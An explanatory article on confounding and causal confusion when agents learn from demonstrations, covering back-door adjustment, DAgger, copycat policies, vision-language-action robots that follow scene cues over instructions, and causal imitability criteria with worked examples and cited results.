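# Confounding when agents learn to act from demonstrations and recorded trajectories

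## Learning to act from records of what others did

In machine learning, an agent is a program that receives observations from an environment and chooses actions, which partly determine what it observes next. Many agents learn by trial and error, called reinforcement learning, in which the program acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards actions that earned more. An agent can also learn from records of people or other programs doing the task. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) traces this practice to work by Widrow and Smith in 1964. Such records often exist already, and using them means that a partly trained program doesn't have to control a real car in order to learn. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of medicine, where hospitals hold the treatment histories of real patients but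 no clinician would let a partly trained program treat new ones.

Somebody chose the actions in such records for reasons that may be missing from the records or hard to separate from other things in them. A program can then predict the recorded behaviour very well and still act badly. Trial and error mostly avoids this problem, much of which comes from what statisticians call confounding.

### Trajectories, policies and returns

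A trajectory is a recorded sequence of observations, actions and rewards from one attempt at a task, such as one drive across town or one patient's course of treatment. The return is the total reward over a trajectory, or from some point in it onward. A policy is the rule by which an agent picks its next action from what it has observed so far, and it may assign probabilities to actions instead of fixing one. The behaviour policy is the rule, or mixture of rules, used to choose the actions in the record. When hundreds of doctors have contributed to one hospital's files, the behaviour policy is a blend that no single doctor follows.

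*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) distinguishes the state of the world from the internal state that an agent updates after each observation. In a game like chess, the two can be the same because the whole board is visible. A doctor observes only part of a patient's state, and a program that reads the doctor's notes has even less information.

A model trained on trajectories assigns probabilities to what comes next, given the sequence so far. The simplest way to turn it into an agent is behavioural cloning. The model learns by supervised learning to predict the action of the demonstrator (whoever chose the recorded actions) from the observation, and the agent carries out whatever the model predicts. Cloning needs no rewards, but it copies the demonstrator's weaknesses as well as their skill.

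The alternative is to predict what the demonstrator did when things went well. In success conditioning, each attempt is judged a success or a failure, and the agent imitates only the actions from the successes. A return-conditioned policy instead uses a numerical score, the return, and takes the action the model predicts given that a specified return will follow. Decision transformers, which are sequence models that take a target return as part of their input, work this way. These methods are meant to produce a policy that performs better than the average attempt in a record of mixed quality.

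### The stronger drug and the sicker patient

*Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) describes a doctor who gives expensive treatments to very ill patients and cheap ones to patients who would probably recover anyway. Even if the treatments work equally well, patients who get the expensive one will have worse outcomes on average. The comparison is even more misleading when the expensive treatment is better, as in this invented example. A hospital treats 1,000 patients, half of them severely ill.

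| Condition | Drug | Patients | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Stronger | 400 | 200 (50%) |
| Severe | Weaker | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Mild | Stronger | 100 | 90 (90%) |
| Mild | Weaker | 400 | 320 (80%) |

The stronger drug has a higher recovery rate than the weaker one among both the severely ill and the mildly ill. But across the two groups combined, 290 of the 500 patients on the stronger drug recovered (58%), compared with 350 of the 500 on the weaker one (70%).

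The 58% is P(recovery | stronger drug), the recovery rate among patients for whom doctors chose that drug. Anyone deciding what to prescribe needs P(recovery | do(stronger drug)), the recovery rate if every patient received it. The expression do(a) denotes an intervention that sets the action from outside, so the action carries no information about what normally causes it. If severity is the only thing that influences both prescription and recovery, the interventional rate is half of 50% plus half of 90%, or 70%, for the stronger drug, and half of 30% plus half of 80%, or 55%, for the weaker one. The stronger drug then has a recovery rate 15 points higher than the weaker drug's, although it appeared 12 points lower in the records.

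Severity is the confounder here, and the calculation that removed its influence is the back-door adjustment. For an action a, an outcome y and a confounder z:

P(y | do(a)) = Σ P(y | a, z) × P(z), summed over all values of z.

The ordinary conditional probability P(y | a) is the same sum with P(z | a) in place of P(z). Severe cases make up 80% of the patients on the stronger drug but 50% of all patients, so the adjustment gives them a weight of 50% instead of 80%. The name comes from causal diagrams, in which a "back door" is a path from action to outcome that starts with an arrow pointing into the action. The variables in z must block every such path, and none may be an effect of the action. For example, adjusting for a fever that the drug brings down would hide part of the drug's benefit.

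Both terms in the sum contain z, so the method fails if the records omit z. Without the severity column, only the 58% and 70% remain. Those two numbers fit the hospital above, but they fit equally well a hospital where doctors assign drugs by tossing a coin and the stronger drug does harm. Data on ten million more patients would make these percentages more precise but still not distinguish the two hospitals. Kaddour and colleagues call such an effect non-identifiable, meaning that no amount of the same kind of data can isolate it. Other methods can sometimes deal with an unrecorded confounder, but they need another recorded variable, such as an intermediate step between the action and the outcome. The adjustment also requires that doctors sometimes gave each drug to each kind of patient, since otherwise one of the rows would be empty.

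In the same example, the doctors achieved 64% recovery overall. A behavioural clone that cannot observe severity learns that half the patients got each drug, so it chooses between the drugs at random with equal probability and achieves 62.5%. Another agent might learn only from the patients who recovered. Of those 640 patients, 350 had taken the weaker drug. If the agent always takes the likelier action, it gives everybody the weaker drug, and recovery falls to 55%, which is worse than copying the doctors without selecting for good outcomes.

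*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) gives a sufficient condition for reading a record at face value. If the variables one conditions on include every direct cause of the action, and the action precedes the outcome, then conditional and interventional probabilities agree. In the hospital example, conditioning on severity is enough. Schulte and Poupart argue that an agent learning from its own trials meets the condition automatically, because it has access to whatever determined its choices. In their sporting example, an injury affects both whether a player shoots and whether the shot goes in, and the player knows about the injury but the coach in the stands does not. They see a danger of confounding when an agent learns from other people's records, follows a different policy from the one in the records, and observes less than the people who acted. Records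 of Go games don't pose this problem, since both players see the whole board.

That conclusion concerns the effect of actions on rewards. It does not clear behavioural cloning, which depends on a separate causal question.

### Two causal questions and one word

De Haan and colleagues ask how intervening on an observation would change the demonstrator's action, P(action | do(observation)). A clone needs the answer because it has to react as the demonstrator would when circumstances change. Their standard example is a brake light on the dashboard, which predicts braking but doesn't cause it. Even if the camera image contains everything the clone needs, the clone may still rely on the wrong part of it.

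The literature uses "confounder" differently for these two questions. De Haan and colleagues use it for the previous state and action, which affect what the demonstrator sees now and so create misleading correlations with what the demonstrator does next. A trajectory normally contains both. Schulte and Poupart reserve the word for a common cause that the learner does not observe. Kaddour and colleagues allow observed confounders and use "hidden confounding" when the confounder is unobserved.

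From here on, a confounder is any variable that influences both an action and something else in the record, creating an association between them beyond any effect one has on the other. A hidden confounder is one that is not recorded.

### When the learner leaves the demonstrator's path

A cloned policy learns from situations that the demonstrator reached. Once it acts for itself, its own choices determine where it goes. Levine and colleagues write the probability of a trajectory as a product in which the policy and the environment take turns:

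P(trajectory) = P(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × T(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × …

Here s is the state of the world, a is the action, π is the policy, and T is the environment's rule for producing the next state. Replacing the demonstrator's policy with a learned one leaves T unchanged but changes π at every step, and these changes multiply across steps. Distribution shift is the resulting difference between the situations in the training record and those the learner meets when it acts.

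*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that if a clone errs with probability ε in the situations its demonstrator visits, its expected extra cost over a task of T steps can reach T²ε, where the cost per step is at most 1. The clone has T chances to slip, each with probability about ε, and a slip can put it somewhere unfamiliar, where it may go on making mistakes for up to T more steps. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a hundred steps, the bound allows ten expected mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors did not lead to further errors. The bound describes the worst case, but in some problems the cost does grow with the square of T.

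Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The demonstrator first performs the task, and a policy learns to imitate the demonstrations. That policy then acts, and the demonstrator labels each state it reaches with the action he or she would have taken there. DAgger adds these pairs to the existing data, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats the cycle. After a few rounds, the training set includes the difficult states the learner gets itself into and the actions the demonstrator would take to recover.

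Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game with a track that floats in space, where a human player supplied the steering. Behavioural cloning did not improve with more laps of data, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each using one lap of about 1,000 data points, the policy never fell off the track. In a Super Mario game, the cloned Mario kept getting stuck against obstacles. The demonstrator, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them, so the training data had no examples of getting free. DAgger's best variant covered about 3,030 units of stages that averaged 4,200 to 4,300. It may have fallen short because the learner used simple linear classifiers, or because it worked from image features while the planner had access to the game's internal state, but the experiment does not show which.

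The benefit depends on how much the learner's actions shape what it sees next. When Ross and colleagues applied the method to reading handwritten words, the learner affected its input only through its guess at the previous letter, and accuracy rose modestly, from 83.6% to 85.5%.

DAgger's guarantee has conditions too. The extra cost is at most about uTε, where ε is now the error of the best available policy on the collected data and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If a single mistake cannot be corrected, u can grow in proportion to T, and DAgger loses its advantage over cloning. ε also cannot fall to zero if the demonstrator's choices depend on something the learner cannot observe. Even if a doctor labelled every prescription the agent made, an agent that could not observe severity would still have to guess.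 Labels may also be hard to obtain. De Haan and colleagues point out that it may not be possible to put a human driver into the dangerous situations a learner gets into.

### Five failures

Confounding and distribution shift underlie several of the failures in the table below, but they need different remedies. "More of the same data" means further trajectories from the same behaviour policy, with the same variables recorded. Such data reduces noise but does not help when the estimate converges to the wrong quantity, as with the pooled recovery rates. When a clone relies on a wrong cue, more data helps only sometimes. When de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the observations in several control tasks and video games, some clones needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as they had without it, and others never did.

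An agent can also draw wrong conclusions from its own actions. In the hospital, 80% of patients on the stronger drug are severely ill. Suppose a model without access to severity prescribes that drug at random, then treats the prescription as if a doctor had written it. Its estimated probability that the patient is severely ill rises from 50% to 80%, although a random prescription carries no information about the patient.

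| Failure | What is unobserved or misread | Would more of the same data cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong cue | The learner relies on something that accompanies the demonstrator's action instead of its cause | Sometimes, but it may take far more data |
| Hidden information | The demonstrator acted on a fact that the learner cannot observe | No; the learner needs the missing variable |
| Own action taken as evidence | The model treats an action it generated as a sign of what a demonstrator knew | No; more data only strengthens the inference |
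| Luck taken for skill | Chance produced the good result and the action gets the credit | No, as long as the learner looks only at what preceded good results |
| Later actions assumed to be average | The model values an action as if a typical agent from the record will take the steps after it | No; the record lacks what follows when this agent continues |

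## Causal confusion, or copying a cue that did not cause the action

Causal confusion, which de Haan and colleagues also call causal misidentification, occurs when a clone relies on a cue that did not cause the demonstrated action. In their brake-light example, two cars learn from the same recorded drives. The first car's network receives an image of the windshield and dashboard, and the second car's network receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both networks learn to predict the driver's braking with little error, but only the second car drives well. The first has learned to brake when the dashboard's brake light is on, and that light comes on only once the car is braking.

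The light and the braking are correlated because both result from what happened a moment ago. The driver saw a pedestrian and pressed the brake, which switched on the light. The pedestrian is probably still in the road, so the driver is still braking. In de Haan and colleagues' causal graph, the parts of the camera image that influence the driver's next action, such as the pedestrian, are called causes. The rest, such as the light, are nuisance variables, which correlate with the next action only because the previous state and action influenced both. An intervention on the light, such as switching it on by hand, would not make the driver brake.

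### How the wrong cue wins

An invented example shows why training favours the light. Suppose the driver repeatedly brakes for 20 video frames and then drives on for 80, and the light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking in the frame before. The rule "brake if the light is on" is 98% accurate, because it is wrong only in the frame where braking starts and the frame where it ends. The driver follows the rule "brake if someone is in the road", but pedestrians are harder to detect than a light. A network that uses the driver's rule but misjudges whether someone is in the road in 3% of frames is only 97% accurate.

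On the road, the pedestrian rule instead does better than the light rule. The light is off when the car sets out, and a car that follows the light rule never turns it on, so it misses every stop. A car that follows the pedestrian rule makes scattered errors and usually corrects them a frame later.

A network can combine both cues. But once it uses the light, detecting pedestrians improves its predictions in only two frames out of a hundred, so training does little to improve detection.

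The usual check in supervised learning is to measure prediction error on held-out data. That check cannot reveal the fault, because the held-out frames come from the same driver and the light accompanies braking there too. The association breaks only when the policy's own actions control the light.

### Experiments with a planted cue

De Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the input of five tasks: MountainCar, in which a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The demonstrators were programs trained by reinforcement learning. In the first two tasks, the previous action was included among the other numbers in the input, and the learner was not given its position. The control version had random noise in its place. In the Atari games, the previous action appeared as a small digit in the corner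 of the screen, and the control version had no such digit.

Both versions used the same network designs and demonstrations, and both reached almost zero error on held-back demonstrations. But the clones that received the previous action earned less reward when they acted. In Pong, the clone with the extra digit predicted the held-back actions better than the control but played worse.

De Haan and colleagues reproduce driving results from Wang and colleagues (2019), who did not deliberately add a cue. Wang and colleagues trained policies to drive in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* from an overhead view, and one policy also received the car's recent positions.

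| Policy | "Perplexity" on held-back data | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The first column probably shows a log loss, because perplexity cannot be below 1. Lower is better for both. The policy with history predicted the demonstrator better than the policy without it, but drove just over half as far and collided about twice as often, although the collision counts vary widely. Ordinary overfitting would have made its predictions on held-out data worse.

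De Haan and colleagues infer that the policy used the history to work out what the driver had just done. The comparison is consistent with this but does not rule out other explanations, since a position history also contains useful information such as speed. De Haan and colleagues also say that Codevilla and colleagues later confirmed causal confusion in realistic driving settings.

### Searching for the inputs that matter

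The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose is to find out which inputs are causes and to ignore the others. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes, too many to train a policy for each. They train one network to stand in for all of them:

1. For each training example, pick a random subset of the inputs and set the others to zero.
2. Give the network the remaining values, together with a list of which inputs were kept.
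3. Train it to predict the demonstrator's action from these.

The trained network can act on any subset, so it contains one policy that uses only the light, another that uses only the pedestrian, and so on. De Haan and colleagues offer two ways to choose among them.

The first is to let the policies act. The program picks a subset, runs the policy for that subset for one episode and records the return. It then fits a linear regression to estimate how much each input adds to the return, and picks later subsets favoring the inputs that seem to help. With 30 inputs there are over a billion subsets, but the regression has only 30 input weights to estimate. However, it can miss two inputs that are useful only together.

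The second way is to ask the demonstrator. The program collects states by running a mixture of the policies, selects the states where the policies disagree most, and asks what the demonstrator would do there. A pedestrian in the road with the brake light off would be such a state. The program then chooses the subset whose policy best matches the answers.

In MountainCar and Hopper, choosing by return selected the true causes and performed nearly as well as the control version after tens of episodes. GAIL, which trains an imitator until its trajectories resemble the demonstrator's, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper. Asking the demonstrator also helped in both tasks, and one MountainCar test used only 20 questions. DAgger needed hundreds of questions to reach similar rewards in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper.

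On the Atari games, asking the demonstrator did not work. De Haan and colleagues suggest this is because agreement with the demonstrator is an imperfect substitute for reward. Choosing by return worked, and it matched the comparable unconfounded policy in Pong and UpNDown.

All this assumes that causes and nuisance variables arrive as separate inputs. A camera image is a grid of pixels, so de Haan and colleagues first trained another network to compress each Atari frame into 30 or 50 numbers, hoping that each number would describe one feature of the scene. To test how much the separation matters, they mixed MountainCar's three inputs by a fixed rotation. The reward fell from −137 to −145 when they selected by return and from −140 to −165 when they asked the demonstrator.

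Standard methods of causal discovery would fail to identify the causes in MountainCar from the record alone, though that would be the easier approach. These methods check whether an input still helps to predict the action once the previous state and action are known. The two true causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information about the action, and the nuisance variable carried 0.654. Given the previous state and action, these figures fell to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027. By this test, none of the three would count as a cause of the action, and the nuisance variable would come closest. The car's present position and speed follow exactly from its previous state and action, so they add no further information, and a longer record would not change that.

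### The copycat problem

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, argue that the nuisance variable is very often the demonstrator's previous action. Designers often give a policy several recent frames because a single image doesn't show how fast other cars are moving, but successive frames also reveal what the driver just did. If a driver waits at a red light and sets off when it turns green, a policy that repeats the driver's last action is right at every moment except the switch from brake to throttle, yet it stays stopped when it drives by itself.

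In their account, the problem arises when the demonstrator's successive actions resemble each other and the learner can recover the previous action from what it observes. They looked for it in six simulated robots, giving the clones joint positions from two successive frames but no velocities. For each robot, they trained a separate predictor to guess the next action from the previous nine. Its error was lower on the clone's actions than on the demonstrator's for all six robots, and about an eighth as large for Hopper. One walking robot fell because its right knee repeated its last movement instead of bending, and some clones of a running robot never started to move.

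A clone that only smoothed out the demonstrator's noise would also be easier to predict. Wen and colleagues' better evidence is that clones earned a smaller share of the demonstrator's reward on tasks where the clones' actions had become more predictable, though they compared only six tasks.

In the same experiments, clones given two frames did better than clones given one frame on five of the six tasks, so extra information does not always hurt. The running robot's score rose from −38 to 820. The second frame supplied the missing velocities but also revealed the previous action. Removing the history would therefore have stopped the copying but lost the velocities.

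Wen and colleagues therefore tried to remove only the harmful information. Their policy encodes its observations, then chooses an action from the encoding. During training, a second network learns to predict the previous action from that encoding, while the encoder learns to make the prediction less accurate. Since the current and previous actions are usually alike, hiding everything about the previous action would also hide information the policy needs. To prevent this, the second network also receives the current action, so hiding what the two actions have in common doesn't make its predictions worse. A further penalty limits how much information the encoding carries.

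| Task | Two-frame clone | Wen and colleagues' method | DAgger, 1,000 questions | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 293 | 1,086 | 1,120 | 1,780 |
| Walker2d | 592 | 1,296 | 2,170 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | 820 | 1,250 | 1,270 | 1,336 |

Unlike DAgger, which repeatedly queries the demonstrator, the method uses only the recorded demonstrations. In Hopper, a version without the information penalty had more than ten times the plain clone's prediction error on test data but earned more than twice the reward. Choosing the policy with the lower prediction error would have meant choosing the plain clone, which was the copycat.

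Wen and colleagues' method requires the designer to know in advance that the previous action is the nuisance variable. They also report that the improvement in image-based tasks was not significant. De Haan and colleagues' search does not require this knowledge, but it did worse than the new method in these tasks, scoring 145 in Hopper. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the search's failure to separate the inputs.

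### Hiding objects and recording gaze

Policies that take images as input need another way to learn what to ignore. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2021) starts from the observation that a Pong policy trained by behavioral cloning on ordinary screens plays badly when the score display is covered, although the score has no bearing on where to move the paddle. A policy trained with the score covered plays well on both kinds of screen.

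The OREO method doesn't require anyone to name the misleading object. A network first learns to describe each part of the screen with a code from a fixed list, and parts that look alike, such as the two paddles, tend to get the same or similar codes. While the policy trains, OREO deletes all the parts that share a code, with probability one half for each code. The policy cannot depend on any single object, because that object is missing half the time.

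Park and colleagues tested OREO on 27 Atari games with the previous action printed on the screen. They used a scale where random play scores 0% and a human scores 100%. Plain cloning averaged 73.2% across the games and OREO averaged 105.6%. The median rose less, from 44.1% to 51.2%, and OREO did worse than plain cloning in some games, including Asterix and Breakout. OREO assumes that the misleading cue is an object the codes can pick out. It also deletes true causes as often as false ones, so the policy has to learn to act without either.

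Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, get the missing information from the demonstrator's gaze. They recorded where people looked during 1,160 minutes of Atari play and 71 minutes of simulated driving. During training, a penalty pushes the policy's image network to be most active where the person was looking. A driver watches the pedestrian and ignores the brake light, so the gaze data identifies the cause without anyone answering questions. The policy doesn't need gaze data after training.

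Formally, they require that the policy's action stay the same when an intervention changes the confounding features but not the causes. They prove that this holds if gaze depends only on the causes and the encoding can be fully recovered from the gaze. They acknowledge that neither condition is realistic, because people look at distractions and a good policy needs more information than gaze provides. A policy that always takes the same action would also meet the invariance requirement.

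Across 15 Atari games, GABRIL improved on plain cloning by 13.0% on average, and by 27.1% when the previous action was on the screen. OREO's gains in the same tests were 13.0% and 11.3%. The 179% figure in the abstract compares GABRIL's gain with those of other methods. In driving, GABRIL beat plain cloning by 8.2% on routes from the training data and 8.5% on unseen ones. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say the method was not designed for the copycat problem, in which the misleading cue is temporal and gaze at one point on the screen does not exclude it.

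### Robots that repeat the old task

Most of these experiments used small networks and cues that the researchers had planted. Vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements, are much larger. Developers build them by training models already pretrained on images and text to imitate recorded robot demonstrations. One might expect the pretraining to teach them what an instruction means and so protect them from irrelevant cues.

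In *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested three vision-language-action models, π0.5, GR00T-N1.6 and Being-H0.5, on packing a fast-food order in simulation. Every training episode began with two burgers on the table, and the operator packed one burger and then the fries, so the fries always came next when one burger was left on the table. When Xu and colleagues started an episode with one burger and left the instruction unchanged, the models skipped the burger and went for the fries.

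Like the brake light, the single burger was the result of an earlier action in the training data, but the models treated it as a sign of what to do next. The main text gives no failure rate for this test, so the test shows that the fault occurs but not how often.

In a companion test, the models had learned to pack a burger and then fries, and a burger and then a drink. When asked for fries and then a drink, they succeeded in 5%, 15% and 0% of attempts, compared with 40% to 75% on the sequences they had learned. They tended to reach for the burger, which came first in every training episode.

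In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how much instructions affect what a robot does. They tested this on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, first with the usual instructions and then with none. Finally, they gave new instructions that could be carried out in the same scenes, and recorded whether the robot did the new task or the one it had been trained to do there.

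| Model | Usual instruction | No instruction | New instruction: did the new task | New instruction: did the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

Some of the new tasks involved unfamiliar objects, so the low success rates partly reflect a lack of skill. The last column is better evidence that the robot followed a wrong cue, because the robot carried out a task nobody had asked for. When Fang and colleagues removed the old task's target object from one group of scenes, average success on the new instructions rose from 20% to 40%.

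The confounder here is the task the data collectors had in mind. It determined both how they arranged the scene and what the operator did, so the arrangement predicts the actions almost as well as the instruction does.

Fang and colleagues' remedy is to increase the instruction's influence on the action. They compute one action with the instruction, a₁, and one without it, a₀, and the robot carries out a₀ + ω(a₁ − a₀). Setting ω above 1 exaggerates the difference the instruction makes. When a separately trained vision-only model supplied a₀, π0.5's success rate on new instructions rose from 13.2% to 21.7%.

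An instruction can be a misleading cue too. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the instruction the same but swapped the positions of the requested object and another object. Five of six models almost always closed the gripper where the requested object used to be. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same, but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes.

Zhang and colleagues then kept the scene the same but asked for a different object. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA went to the location from the scene's original task. The three π models mostly went to where the newly requested object had been in its own training scenes. Those models had learned to treat the object's name as a cue for a location.

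In π0.5, the instruction can affect movement directly, or through the image by marking where the named object is. By a stricter count, the unaltered model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 episodes. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. With the direct route blocked, the model still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes in the original scenes. So π0.5 could already locate the moved object, but it usually followed the remembered location.

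Strengthening the instruction as a whole therefore has a weakness, because it amplifies both routes. When Zhang and colleagues amplified the route through the image and suppressed the direct route, the success rate with moved objects rose from 16.6% to 40.8%.

### Would more data or a better model cure it?

Causal confusion is largely ordinary distribution shift, but that does not necessarily mean more data or a better model will remove it. A policy that uses the brake light does no harm as long as the demonstrator is driving, and de Haan and colleagues present the problem as an effect of distribution shift.

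Causal confusion explains failures that the general account of distribution shift leaves out. In that account, small errors take the learner into unfamiliar situations, where it makes more errors. But a car that has learned to repeat its previous action can fail by staying stopped at a green light, before it has strayed anywhere. Distribution shift alone also doesn't explain why adding an input would make a policy worse.

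More data can help only if the record includes cases where the cue or the cause appears without the other. In the invented driving example, this happens in two frames out of every hundred. If the pedestrian fully determines the driver's braking, a network that can fit the data exactly would learn the right rule from enough of those frames. This fits de Haan and colleagues' finding that some confounded clones caught up when they had many more demonstrations. In the burger task, the cue and the cause always appear together, so a million more episodes that begin with two burgers would still be fully consistent with the rule "one burger, so pack the fries".

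Fang and colleagues' results show that models can learn to use instructions when the scenes in the training data don't reveal the task. One group of LIBERO tasks shares a single scene, so the tasks can be distinguished only by their instructions. On these tasks, the three models succeeded 96% to 98% of the time with instructions and only 3% to 10% without, although the same models ignored instructions elsewhere.

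DAgger also supplies this kind of data, since it collects the demonstrator's answers in situations that the learner's own actions produced. But adding variety does not always fix the problem. Wang and colleagues used a method inspired by DAgger to disturb the demonstrator's driving during data collection, and the policy with history still drove worse than the one without it.

*When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the case for a better model. They trained several models on the same two tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle, and then swapped the angles. When the angles differed most, π0 attempted the task that matched the angle instead of the instruction in 99% of the swapped episodes, and π0.5 did so in 100%. SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never did, so the data alone do not determine whether a model adopts the wrong cue.

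A larger or more capable vision-language model does not necessarily make a policy less likely to follow such cues. Gerigk and colleagues also built a version of SmolVLA on Qwen2.5-VL, which had the highest average benchmark scores of the vision-language models they compared, and it often followed the camera angle. The original SmolVLA was also unreliable, completing only 10% of the tasks with exchanged angles. On a physical robot, where cup colour and background both matched the task in training, it followed those cues in 27.5% of the mismatched trials. Zhang and colleagues found that it also followed the scene. A model's resistance to one cue is weak evidence that it will resist another.

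Changing the training helped more. Gerigk and colleagues added a classifier that predicts the task from the visual features, and trained the features to make it fail. The features then became an unstable guide to the task, and the models relied more on the instruction. When the camera angles were swapped, π0's success rose from 0% to 48%, and it stopped following the camera angle altogether. With π0.5, the method worked in two of three training runs; in the third, the model still followed the angle about 90% of the time. The method needs a task label for every demonstration, and each experiment involved only two tasks.

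## Hidden information the demonstrator had and the record lacks

The car that learned to rely on its own brake light could also see the pedestrian, which was a better cue. In other records, the cause of the demonstrator's action is missing, so the learner has no correct cue to choose. This happens in the hospital example if the records omit severity. Masking inputs, hiding objects and following the demonstrator's gaze cannot help in these cases, because they only select among things the learner can observe.

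The imitation gap, J(π_E) − J(π), is the expected return of the demonstrator's policy π_E minus that of the imitator's policy π. The hospital's doctors achieved 64% recovery and the clone 62.5%, a gap of 1.5 percentage points. The gap can also be negative. Giving everyone the stronger drug would achieve 70% recovery, a gap of −6 points, but an imitator trained only on prescriptions cannot learn that this policy is better.

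Other gaps are much larger. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) describes drones that film highway traffic from above. The footage shows the speeds and positions of a car and the car ahead of it, but not the tail light of the car ahead, which the driver also uses. The paper simplifies this to a problem with binary variables. The driver earns a reward of 1 by accelerating when the traffic variable and the tail light match, and by not accelerating when they differ. The driver makes the right choice every time. But the light is equally likely to be on or off in either kind of traffic, so from above the driver seems to accelerate at random. A clone that reproduces these probabilities perfectly earns 0.5 on average, as does every other policy based on the traffic alone.

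### When imitation can still succeed

A learner can sometimes match the demonstrator despite missing information. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim call the demonstrator's performance imitable if the learner can use the record and a causal graph, without seeing any rewards, to find a policy that earns the same distribution of rewards as the demonstrator. The policy must do this in every environment that fits the graph and the record.

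Plain cloning qualifies when the learner observes every direct cause of the action and no hidden confounder affects the action. For other cases they give a test called the π-backdoor criterion, which adapts the back-door adjustment:

1. Delete the arrows that leave the action, so that any association left between action and reward must come from another route.
2. Look for a set of variables Z, all visible to the learner, that removes this association once their values are known.
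3. If such a set exists, copy the demonstrator's action probabilities given Z. If none exists, no policy is guaranteed to match the demonstrator.

In the highway graph, the tail light affects both the driver's action and the reward:

action ← tail light → reward

Knowing the speeds and positions does not block this path, so the criterion fails. Now remove the arrow from the tail light to the reward, so that the reward depends only on the traffic and on what the driver does. The remaining path is:

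action ← tail light ← traffic → reward

Conditioning on the traffic blocks the path through the light, so the criterion holds. The driver still reacts to the light, but within each kind of traffic those reactions are effectively random with respect to the result. A clone that accelerates as often as the driver does in each kind of traffic therefore earns the same average reward, even though it accelerates at different moments.

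The criterion determines whether a guarantee exists, not how large the gap is without one. The hospital fails the test because severity affects both prescription and recovery. Yet a policy that gave the stronger drug to a random 60% of patients would match the doctors' 64% recovery rate exactly (0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 55%). The 60% can't be worked out from the prescriptions without data on severity or outcomes, and the right percentage would be different at another hospital with identical prescriptions.

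Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim show that the probabilities in a record may permit imitation where the graph alone does not. Knowing that some variables are independent only in certain circumstances can sometimes help too. For example, drivers might ignore another car's tail light when that car is far away. Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash (2023) study this kind of independence in *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations*.

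Knowing each action's average effect is not enough to match a demonstrator who chose using hidden information. In another of Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim's examples, the demonstrator sees a coin that the record omits and picks the action that matches it. The action works through a recorded intermediate step, so the record is still enough to estimate each action's average effect. Both actions earn 0.5 on average, but the demonstrator earns 1 because the whole benefit comes from matching the action to the coin.

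### Several decisions in a row

*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) extends the criterion to tasks with many decisions and provides an algorithm for checking it. Each action has its own set of observed variables for the imitator to use. To check one action, the algorithm redraws the graph so that every later action depends only on its own set, because the imitator will be taking it. The action being checked passes if its set blocks every non-causal path to the final reward. It also passes if it can no longer affect the reward in the redrawn graph, for example because later actions override it.

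Across a thousand steps, the graph contains thousands of variables and the sets keep growing. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, July 2026) proposes solving the problem on a short stretch of k + 1 steps and reusing the answer throughout. It proves that this is correct if influences, including hidden ones, reach back at most k steps and the causal structure is the same at every step.

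They tested it on simulated robots in mazes. In one task, a four-legged robot walks through wind. The demonstrator knows which way the robot is facing, while the imitator has only a compass that the wind disturbs. Using the compass does harm, even though it affects nothing, because its reading depends on both the wind and the robot's direction. Once the reading is known, the wind and the direction become associated. For example, if the compass points east and the robot is facing north, the wind must be disturbing the compass. The direction influences the demonstrator's action and the wind influences the chance of reaching the goal, so using the compass creates a spurious association between action and reward. The criterion therefore excludes the compass and keeps the robot's position, joint angles and velocities. A second task replaces the four-legged robot with a humanoid, the wind with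 earth tremors and the compass with a vibration sensor.

| Task | Demonstrator | Cloning with all sensors | Cloning without the misleading sensor | Causal SQIL | Causal IQ-Learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | 87.6% | 0% | 77.9% | 90.7% | 84.3% |
| Ant, large maze | 55.9% | 0% | 39.8% | 45.0% | 58.9% |
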